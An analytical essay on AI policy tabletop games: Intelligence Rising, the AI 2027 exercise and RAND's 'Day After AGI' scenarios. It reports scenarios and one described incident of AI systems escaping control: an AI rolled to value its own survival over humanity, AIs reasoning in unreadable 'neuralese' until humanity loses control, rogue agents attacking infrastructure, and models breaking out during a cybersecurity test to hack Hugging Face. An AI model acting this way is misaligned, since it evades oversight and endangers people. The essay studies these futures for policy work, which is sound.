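Gruetzemacher facilitated one online game for participants from an AI safety training programme, who later published separate accounts of it. Two of them played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

The China player had played before and had asked for the role. He expected the others to be kind people who wanted AI to turn out safe, and he planned to exploit that. From the first round he secretly invested in cyber power while appearing cooperative in public. Cyber power was a good choice because China started with 5 points to the United States' 4, and any team that stayed three points ahead of every other team for a round, in any one of the four scores, won the game.

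The Americans first proposed only that everyone should publish their safety research, but over six years of game time the proposal grew into a treaty, the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where the teams negotiated it. Each government promised to stop its own company from advancing AI capabilities. Other companies, such as OpenAI, which the facilitator controlled, had not signed and kept advancing theirs. When the China player copied out a revised draft, he left out a clause under which China would renounce hacking and give up a point of cyber power. The American player signed in a hurry and did not notice. The two countries also sank each other's ships near Taiwan, but they de-escalated because the agreement depended on peace.

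China then came close to winning on cyber power. To prevent that, the Americans told Alphabet that they would ignore it if the company developed autonomous cyber weapons, in breach of their own treaty. Alphabet went further and openly researched human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI. The Americans had already used both of their actions for the turn, and one of them spent the remaining two minutes frustrated.

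China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. The attack left the company with so little research talent that it had only one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. American voters had elected a populist president, who responded with strategic nuclear weapons. China still won, because its cyber network was too widely dispersed to destroy. China spent years checking the safety of its comprehensive AI services before deploying them, passed a safety roll on a ten-sided die, and used the system to establish communist rule over the world.

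The American player who had pulled his hair out wrote that he had never before had a gut feeling for how a few minutes of confusion could end in catastrophe. But the rules also did much to cause the catastrophe. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research in secret but had not understood how secret moves worked. The Americans broke the treaty to deny China a victory on points, and one of them later wished for a version that everybody could win together. With a clearer explanation of secret moves, or without the three-point rule, the same five people might have finished the game with the treaty intact.

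### What the facilitators reported

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked back on 43 games that he, Avin and Fox had facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement that takes a strong interest in AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
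| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

The list has no category for government bodies, although the game was intended partly for government policy teams. In 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he still wanted to bring the game to people in Washington.

Alexander Saeri, the only member of the research team who had not facilitated the games, organised the collection of the facilitators' recollections. He gave them the forms they had filled in after their games. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how facilitating had changed their views. In a joint session, they sorted their notes into clusters on an online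 whiteboard and agreed on a label for each. The question about recurring storylines and behaviours produced twelve clusters.

Several of the clusters concern trust. Blocs usually formed along national lines. The Chinese government and its company often planned their moves at the same table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government typically had to offer its companies incentives, such as favourable regulation, and American companies deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did.

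Deception was common in most games. A company might sign a treaty against advancing AI and secretly keep advancing it, and teams publicly condemned what they were doing themselves. Company players spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but then put most of their research into capabilities and hurried to add safety work at the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy the final system whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever did.

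That finding seems to conflict with the game described above, in which China spent years on safety checks. Perhaps the facilitators did not count this as a delay, because China had already beaten its rivals and lost nothing by waiting. In that case, they found only that no team waited while another might overtake it. This would also fit their observation that games often went better when players paused research earlier, before anyone could build AGI.

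Races often drove the two governments to negotiate in the last turns, when they had little time and usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they did sign a rushed agreement, one side often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. Agreements to slow down or to build the final system jointly were rare, and usually at least one signatory with a lot of research capacity cheated.

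The losing bloc often attacked when its rival was about to deploy its AI, because it expected to live under the rival's values from then on. Over the years, the facilitators grew more afraid of such a war. They came to believe that a good ending depended critically on a guarantee that both democracies and non-democracies could keep their systems of government. They think the best chance comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and then agreeing on treaties with rigorous verification. Players who did all this usually still had to make a safety roll.

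### How much the rules decide

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed the game, ruled on the players' moves and co-wrote the paper about the results. They acknowledge that they pushed the story in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly". They also exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had limited records to support their memories of the 43 games. They had documentation forms for only 17 and reports written for clients for about a quarter. A nuclear war in a game is easier to remember three years later than an uneventful treaty that held. They also describe most frequencies in phrases such as "in quite a few games", which could mean 8 or 25.

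The rules themselves favour several of the findings:

| What the facilitators saw | What in the game favours it |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | The designers made progress fast and had companies create new problems unless governments acted early |
| Companies race each other | Teams have separate victory conditions and compete for scarce research talent |
| Teams deceive one another | Every team can make secret moves |
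| Late agreements break down | The facilitator may offer each signatory a secret chance to cheat, and the game is almost over |
| Blocs form by nation | Each country has its own company, although the two are separate teams |

The breakdown of late agreements deserves particular caution, because a team that cheats on the last turn never has to deal with the other side again. Real governments would still have to trade with each other and sign other treaties, which gives them a reason to keep their word that the players lacked. But if the first country to deploy advanced AI gained permanent control, real governments would be in much the same position as the players. How far the finding applies to real governments therefore depends on whether advanced AI would give its first owner that much power, and the answer to that question is built into the game as an assumption.

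The rules had less to do with the national blocs, since nobody told the Chinese teams to act together. But the players already knew that Chinese companies often do what the state wants, so they may have been acting out what they had read.

The same doubt applies to what the facilitators learned about particular governments. They found that players portrayed China as more consistent than the United States in reducing the worst risks, and that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between countries. Over time, the facilitators became more accepting of the idea of China winning an AI race. But the players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were uncomfortable playing Chinese roles. Even American players had trouble switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. The games show how these people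 imagine the Chinese government and the Republican Party, but they are weak evidence about either.

Players were also far from representative of opinion on AI. The organisers found groups by word of mouth, mostly among people already interested in AI risk. In the introductory slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers tell players they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

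This could make the findings about racing more worrying. If people who understand the dangers still rush to deploy, less informed people might do worse. But the players were imitating chief executives, and someone who thinks that AI companies are reckless will play a reckless one. To separate the two explanations, organisers could ask players after the game whether they would have made the same choices themselves. They could also have company executives play the company teams and see whether the executives wait when the facilitator offers them the chance.

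### Can a race game encourage racing?

An older objection to presenting AI this way is that talk of a race can help start one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about the rhetoric of an AI race and its risks in 2018, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite them in warning that powerful actors are tempted to see AI as a race and neglect shared dangers. Axios reports a similar worry among people who think powerful AI can be built safely. They fear that developers who see themselves as racing will make dangerous choices.

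The objection applies to the game because players may learn the wrong lesson. An American official who has just watched China hide its cyber build-up, drop a clause from a treaty and take over the world in the game could decide that her government should have started building trust earlier and insisted on inspections, or that it should have built more cyber weapons and never signed anything. The designers hope for the first conclusion, but the story supports the second nearly as well. Two officials who played in the same game could disagree more sharply afterwards, both using it as an example.

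Avin and colleagues deliberately built conflict into the game. They argue that players make more creative moves when opposed, and that the most useful scenarios are the surprising ones. Schelling defended the RAND games on similar grounds. The designers also limited the supply of research talent to create tension, but they do not present racing as a winning strategy. In their early games, a good outcome for all players often required cooperation on safety and some limits on destabilising uses of AI. Cooperation came more easily when it began early or when players recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology close to completion.

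These are good reasons to include conflict, and the game would be less believable without it, since AI companies do compete. But these reasons do not justify every rule that produces conflict. The rule that a three-point lead in cyber power wins the game outright helped to destroy the Singapore Agreement, and it is hard to see what real event such a win corresponds to. Players could still compete for money and influence if the rules also included an ending that counted as a victory for everyone.

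Organisers could test whether such a change matters by randomly giving half the tables a shared victory condition and, a few weeks later, asking all the players whether their country should speed up AI development to stay ahead. If players from the ordinary tables were keener to speed up, the critics would be right about this set of rules. A comparison group of readers would show whether the game itself makes people keener on racing.

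### Whether the players changed their minds

The facilitators think the game can change players' beliefs considerably. They report that it made transformative AI seem possible to players and let them talk openly about subjects that might sound too speculative at work. Many arrived with confident views on how AI would progress and left with more respect for the uncertainty. Advocates of scenario games hope for similar effects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe their observations as impressions formed during the games and immediately afterwards.

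In the first turns of the game, players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they turned to catastrophic risks. The technology tree puts the most dangerous systems at the end, so the players may only have been reacting to the technologies available at each stage. Their shift in focus may not mean that the game left them more worried about catastrophe.

The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, partly to persuade players that it might come sooner than they had expected. Avin and colleagues add that role play suits large and uncertain changes, that a fast story is more engaging, and that nobody can realistically act out the politics of 2100. They say they point out the fast pace in every debriefing. Players may still raise their estimates without having received any evidence, like Ben in the earlier example.

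The game's pace was closer to actual AI progress up to 2024 than its designers had expected. A player who came away in 2020 expecting faster progress would have been better prepared for the next four years, but mostly by luck, because the designers had sped the game up for teaching purposes. If progress had stalled, the same session would have misled players.

Better evidence may exist. CSER says that the organisers survey players before and after games, observe them during play and collect facilitators' assessments, and that the resulting papers "will be published shortly". In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Avin also promised further papers on the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed one such evaluation in 2024, by Lara Mani with Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, on how effective immersive role play is for exploring AI futures. The journal version of their paper still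 described the evaluation as forthcoming in February 2025, and a search for its title and authors found no published version as of October 2026.

If the evaluation is published, its value for the wider AI debate will depend on who filled in the surveys. Someone at an effective altruism conference who already rates AI risk at 9 out of 10 can hardly give a higher score, and making worried people more worried would not bring them closer to the sceptics. To learn whether the game helps opponents talk to each other, the organisers would need more sceptics to play.

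## The AI 2027 exercises: playing out a fast takeoff

In Intelligence Rising, the teams' research choices decide how quickly AI advances. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, runs a game in which AI advances at the fast pace of a published scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads the group. In April 2025 it published the scenario, *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*.

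AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI to speed up its own research. By spring 2027 it has AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and by the end of the year there is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In one of the story's two endings, AIs reason and communicate in "neuralese", strings of numbers that humans cannot read, and humanity loses control of them. In the other, the developers accept weaker AI so they can keep reading its reasoning, and humanity survives.

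In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, explains why its takeoff is so fast. Sceptics expect a takeoff lasting decades because AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and because factories and regulations slow the spread of automation. *AI 2027* treats the shortage of computing power as a smaller obstacle. Most AI researchers surveyed for the scenario said they would work "somewhat faster" with many AI assistants but no extra computing power, and *AI 2027* projects that such gains would compound into a takeoff of about a year. But the survey recorded researchers' expectations rather than actual results, so the estimate depends heavily on the compounding. Alexander argues that if takeoff is that short, there will be no time for safety legislation and the outcome will depend on people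 inside the companies.

### A four-hour session

The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of participants, to write AI 2027. It has since built an exercise around the scenario and reports over 30 runs on its *About Us* page. A session takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

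Play begins in April 2027, just after the American company has built its superhuman programmer and China has stolen it. The group chose this date because it thinks its predictions are nowhere near robust after that point. It doubts that governments would intervene in a major way before then, but thinks they would consider extreme measures afterwards. Because play starts so late, players cannot use 2025 and 2026 to negotiate a treaty or protect the company from theft.

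The AI researcher Steven Adler played the AI in a session with about a dozen people. Two others played the American president and his chief of staff, and another represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the scenario's pace. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and learned that it was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

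The dice reflect a belief, which Adler shares with the group, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended. Someone who expects engineers to solve this problem in time would give the AI good values on more of the possible rolls, and would then get different results even if the players made the same choices. Adler also points out that a human playing the AI cannot plan as well as a superintelligence, so a game in which people defeat the AI may be too reassuring.

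Most sessions end with someone developing superintelligence. The group reports that cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan and a few games have led to a world war, but it gives no counts. These results cannot confirm the scenario, because earlier games helped shape it and it now determines where later games begin. For example, the games open with a theft, so it is not surprising that cyberattacks follow.

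### Two games about a pause

The group has also run variants that change which government wants to slow down. In one, the American government is much more cautious and competent than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In another, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the cautious and competent one, and it considers both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Everyone else behaves as the organisers expect them to in reality. A participant who played both reported that humans easily won the American variant because the pause succeeded, and that the AIs won the Chinese variant just as easily.

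The participant attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and would probably win a race, so China would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal in the American variant, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it for fear of opposing the United States. In "Optimal China", China had little to offer a leading country that was unconcerned about losing control of AI.

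Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose that controlling the future is worth 100 to a country, an equal share is worth 50 and an AI takeover is worth 0. In a race, AI takes over with probability *r*. If it does not, the United States wins 80 per cent of the time and China 20 per cent. A pause lowers the risk of takeover to 5 per cent, and if AI does not take over, the two countries share the future equally.

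| Country | Expected value of racing | Expected value of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 × (1 − *r*) | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |
| China | 20 × (1 − *r*) | 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 |

China gains from the pause whatever the risk, because racing is never worth more than 20 to it. The United States gains only if it thinks a race carries more than about a 41 per cent risk of takeover. China would therefore agree to pause if the United States were worried enough to propose it, but a worried China would first have to convince the United States that the danger is real.

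China could also offer the United States a larger share. With 70 per cent of the future, the United States would get 66.5 from a pause and would prefer pausing at any risk above about 17 per cent. But China's role required it to treat American dominance as unacceptable, which made such an offer difficult. Some of its weakness in the game may therefore have come from its instructions rather than from the balance of power.

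The game started about nine months before superintelligence, which worsened China's position by leaving little time to build an alliance or bargain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander estimates that the technology for governments to check what happens inside each other's data centres would take one to two years to get ready. If that is right, even two willing governments could not verify a pause agreed nine months before superintelligence unless someone had started on the technology earlier.

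Participants who start an exercise arguing about whether a pause is possible can leave with narrower questions about which country has to want it, what that country can offer and how early it has to start. Some of these questions are easier to agree on. A sceptic who puts the chance of a pause at 5 per cent and an advocate who puts it at 50 per cent could both support funding verification technology now, if it costs little compared with the value of a pause.

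The two games do not prove that a pause needs American leadership. The players, the rulings and the AI's values may have differed between them. Suppose half of the possible dice rolls produce a dangerous AI, and the AI's values alone decide whether humans win. There would then be a one in four chance (0.5 × 0.5) that humans win the first game and lose the second, regardless of which country was cautious. Kokotajlo thought that China could have pushed for a deal more aggressively early on, and wanted to try the variant again. A fair comparison would need many randomised runs of both variants, with the same starting date and mix of AI values.

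As Schelling argued, a single game can still turn up something worth checking. In "Optimal China", missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, which makes most new AI chips, immediately became more important because a month of its production now equalled a larger share of the remaining computing power. Analysts can check that reasoning without replaying the game.

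### Testing a policy by writing a story

The AI Futures Project also uses stories to test policies without a game, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the group asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether any government or company is ignoring its own interests. If the writer can't produce a plausible story, something is wrong with the proposal. A plausible story shows only that the policy deserves further examination.

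Some people advise the United States to beat China to human-level AI. A scenario that follows this advice has to continue after the United States wins, when China is perhaps a year behind and racing to catch up. People who give this advice do not yet have a strategy if they can't say whether the United States would then sabotage Chinese laboratories, sell China access to its AI, or do nothing.

The group applies the same test to liability laws, which make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has to choose between relying on an AI it does not fully trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind. The group doubts that the threat of a lawsuit would settle that choice. A supporter of liability can answer that the laws are meant for other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and the group accepts this as a fair reply. The two sides then disagree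 about which dangers are likely, rather than about whether liability is a good idea in general.

Scenario scrutiny also led the group to change one of its own plans. While drafting a story in which the United States and China paused before either had built a superhuman programmer, the writers noticed that a robust agreement would depend on verification technology, much of which did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and say this changed their policy priorities. Nobody outside the group has checked this account, but it is more specific than most reports of what scenarios achieve because it identifies both a flaw and its correction.

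Playing a game tests a plan more severely than writing a story does, because a writer controls every character. A player whose job is to get round an agreement will look for gaps its author missed. The group makes a similar point in favour of its tabletop exercise, where each player follows the interests of one role.

One reader of the group's blog objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on impulse, so a story in which governments follow their interests may mislead. AI Futures Project replied that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author can argue that the behaviour is likely. Another reader pointed out that a scenario also assumes somebody has the authority to pause, verify and enforce. This matters for the American variant of the pause game, which assumes a president willing and able to act, so the easy victory does not show how the United States would get such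 a president.

### Why vivid stories feel likely

Extra detail makes a story less probable, because more things have to happen, but it often makes the story more convincing. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Readers who find every step reasonable may give the whole story a much higher probability.

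People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviets would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, although adding the invasion could not make the prediction more likely.

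Imagining an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. Players who spend four hours acting out a fast takeoff do far more imagining than Carroll's participants did.

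Using a single scenario also carries a risk that people may start from its numbers and adjust them too little. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that such anchoring is more likely when planners use only one scenario. Alexander hopes researchers considering neuralese will remember adopting it as the decision that doomed humanity in *AI 2027*. That memory might prompt them to look harder at the danger, but it could also mislead them, because an ending the authors chose is not evidence that neuralese is dangerous.

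The authors accept much of this criticism. They acknowledge that writing a detailed scenario can lead people to overestimate its likelihood, and they consider anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of the method. They recommend policies that would also work in other plausible futures, and are writing several scenarios with different starting conditions. They also ask outside reviewers to look for confusion, and argue that writing a scenario removes more confusion than abstract argument does.

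Kokotajlo says in *AI 2027* that another reason to write a detailed story is that concrete predictions let people evaluate years later who was right. The group offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

*AI 2027* is right that planning can be worthwhile even if the exact story is unlikely. A treaty prepared for its scenario could still be useful if takeoff began in 2031 at a different company. Its claim that scenarios reduce confusion is harder to accept, because it cites no comparison between people who read a scenario and people who read the same argument without one. Encouraging rival scenarios is a better safeguard, and some organisations publish sets of futures with several takeoff speeds for that reason, but a player in the tabletop exercise experiences only one.

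### How the pace compares with events

*AI 2027* includes dated predictions, so the AI Futures Project can compare them with what has happened. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on a widely used programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent.

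The estimate depends on how the group combines the measures. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The group preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which would otherwise have dominated the result.

In August the group raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If progress continued at 75 per cent, the leading AI company would have AI that could replace its human programmers by mid-2027. Part of the increase may come from the group's decision to remove some older predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. In the scenario, China's government had brought the country's AI projects together and given high priority to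 acquiring computing power by mid-2026. The group judged that this important political development had not occurred.

Events have therefore been slower than the scenario but much closer to it than someone expecting decades of gradual progress would have predicted. These comparisons only cover the years before takeoff, so they cannot yet show whether AI that programs better than people would lead to superintelligence within months, the part of the scenario that players act out.

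The game allows roughly nine months between full automation of programming and superintelligence. In February, Kokotajlo's median estimate for this period was longer, at about a year, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was about two years. In August the group also adjusted its forecasting model to include the time needed to train new systems, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. On Lifland's estimate, the cautious China would have had more than twice as long to make a deal, and the verification technology might have been ready before the end. The group could run the same variant over two years to see whether China still loses.

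### Can an advocate host the game?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and describes itself as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments prevent superintelligence from arriving in 2030. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and put them in data centres that both countries can inspect. Alexander reports that the authors expect the search to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They think a country using the remaining hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

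According to Semafor, people who want faster AI development have dismissed the fear behind the proposal. Some people who fear AI even more think the proposal is too weak. One of them wanted limits on what researchers may share, arguing that they might publish a much more efficient way to build AI, which would make controls on large data centres useless. The group replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and said that a longer pause might be better than its own plan.

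The group was not impartial before July. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, had founded an organisation that campaigned for AI safety laws, and Kokotajlo had called for more openness from AI companies when he left OpenAI. The group says its first priority is to get the ideas right, its second is to explain them clearly, and its third is perhaps to influence powerful people. That may well be true, but a sceptic invited to a session cannot verify it.

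Plan A creates a more specific conflict of interest. Alexander explains that the United States makes wise choices in that story because the authors decided it would, while other countries follow their own interests. The American variant of the pause game starts from a similar premise. When a facilitator from the group decides whether a pause succeeds in that game, the ruling can also make a plan that the group wants governments to adopt look better or worse.

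The conflict matters less when the group has no proposal on the game's subject, and a host who has published a position may be easier to challenge than one who keeps it private. The group should still give up some control when it invites people who oppose a pause. A sceptic could choose the odds on the dice and the length of the takeoff, and make rulings jointly with the group's facilitator. The group already lets outsiders run the exercise, so an economist who expects a slow takeoff could host one with a longer timeline and compare the results.

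## RAND's "Day After AGI" games for officials

RAND created the first political-military games in the 1950s. Its Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence now runs two-hour "Day After AGI" games and publishes the results in a series named *Infinite Potential*. The center expects the American government to make its AGI policy mostly in response to crises, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain to settle policy in advance (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Officials can still prepare, and RAND uses the games to find out what they would wish they had ready the day after a crisis.

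### How a session runs

Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents one office, such as the Treasury or the State Department. Players don't need to prepare or to imitate the person who heads their office.

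An expert opens with a briefing on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course to the president. The scenario then advances, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their first advice. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify earlier actions that could have prevented it.

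RAND writes both turns before the session, so the players' first advice does not change what happens next. In this respect the exercise is more like FEMA's basic tabletop than a wargame. Because the script is fixed, every group faces nearly the same crisis, and no umpire can steer the ending towards a favourite conclusion during play.

Note-takers record the issues on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they wanted written. They also record needs that the discussion only implied. Almost any session recorded this way will produce a list of missing capabilities and plans, so the more informative results are which ones the players chose and whether other groups chose the same ones.

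Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions by October 2025 across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or 13 to 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a later web page, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The 2026 reports draw on overlapping sets of games, so adding their counts together would count some games twice. RAND's synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games in five scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026) also covers 26 games, in two scenarios. The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both reports.

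### Two Moonshots: rival claims to AGI

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support.

RAND ran the scenario six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players had to decide whether to believe either claim, and wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. Players also debated what was holding American companies back. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and the players discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

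Players disagreed about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The advice also depended on how much time players thought the government had, and that depended on how they defined AGI. Some definitions require only that a system match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise how quickly it would go far beyond them. A player who uses one of the latter has already assumed a fast takeoff.

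This is close to what advocates of scenario games hope for, because an argument about whether to race turned into narrower arguments about how long a lead would last and how much time was left. But the players gave their beliefs and their advice in the same conversation, so a player who had always favoured racing could have picked the belief that justified it. RAND could check by telling half the groups that the first country to reach AGI will keep its lead for decades, and the other half that rivals will catch up in six months. If the players still split in the same way, their disagreement did not depend on how long the lead would last.

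### Robot Insurgency: before and after attribution

The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

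RAND ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States and China would have to work together to lock down networks quickly. The players saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

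The table uses invented scores, from 0 for the worst result to 100 for the best, to show why they cared so much about attribution. It leaves out terrorists for simplicity.

| Response | If China did it | If a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 70 | 0 |
| Cooperate with China | 20 | 80 |
| Only protect networks at home | 50 | 50 |

Let *p* be the probability that China did it. Mobilising has an expected score of 70*p*, and cooperating has 80 − 60*p*. Cooperating is best if *p* is below 50 per cent, and mobilising is best if *p* is above about 71 per cent. In between, it is best for the committee to protect its networks and wait. An official who puts *p* at 40 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 80 per cent will give the president opposite advice, even if they agree on every number in the table. At 60 per cent, the committee's best option has an expected score of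 50, but finding out who was responsible before choosing would raise that to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 80 = 74.

The players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as defending critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might control and planning how to disable dangerous robots. People who disagree about AI risk can often agree on such measures, because a backup system for a hospital, for example, helps against criminals as well as a rogue AI.

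In the second turn, players in all four runs said that cooperation with China was vital, which would have contradicted any earlier advice to mobilise against it. They said the two governments should set up a back channel before any such crisis. They also wanted ways to attack the agents, from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos.

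In two runs, players argued over whether the government should encourage ordinary people to destroy robots and other machines that might be dangerous. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed. The players did not settle the question, and agreed only that the government would need effective public messaging whatever it decided.

The scenario's premise became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its models had got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a popular online AI community. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that the models did so to achieve the test's original aim. The committee in Robot Insurgency, however, never learns what the agents it faces are trying to achieve, which makes its problem much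 harder.

### Cyber Surprise: a disappearing advantage

In Cyber Surprise, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can find and repair flaws in software. China begins patching its networks rapidly, and the United States loses access that its spies had used for years. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications, and others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests but does not prove that the Chinese government is responsible. An AI could have escaped its operators' control, or somebody else could be taking advantage of the confusion.

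RAND held six sessions in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior security officials. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, many players argued aggressively for sabotaging the Chinese system or exploiting any remaining access before it vanished, and some proposed stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use-it-or-lose-it". Yet they knew little about what the Chinese system could do, or even how advanced comparable American systems were.

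The deadline was a poor reason to attack, though it did justify deciding quickly. If sabotage would do more harm than good, the United States would lose little by missing its chance. An attack might also destroy evidence of who was behind the first wave.

The players reacted much like the teams with a cyber exploit in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Fear of losing access to Chinese networks may have made them bolder, but some players may already have been hawkish when they arrived. To find out whether the fear had an effect, RAND would need comparison groups whose access was secure.

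No player represented China. Repairing one's own software is a defensive act, and a Chinese player could have said, truthfully or not, that this was all China was doing. That player might also not have known who was attacking Taiwan. The Americans had to guess China's intentions and knowledge from their briefings, and many of them assumed the worst.

### European cabinets and economic shocks

RAND has also compiled the results of 17 games it ran between October 2025 and February 2026, all either held or set in Europe. In a separate project, RAND Europe designed three exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

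Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026) that the officials played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an advanced AI model called FlowGPT. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competing model appeared that was just as capable and had few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning people could download it and run it on their own computers.

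In the first turn, ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, although this meant admitting that the government had failed to oversee a company it had promoted. In the second turn, they lost that leverage because nobody controlled the model. A minister who proposes strict rules for developers therefore has to say whether they would work in each situation. If they would work only in the first, she learns that her policy depends on one company controlling the model.

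The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree beforehand on thresholds for deciding this. They also wanted independent experts to evaluate AI models, because they had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous FlowGPT was. They discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

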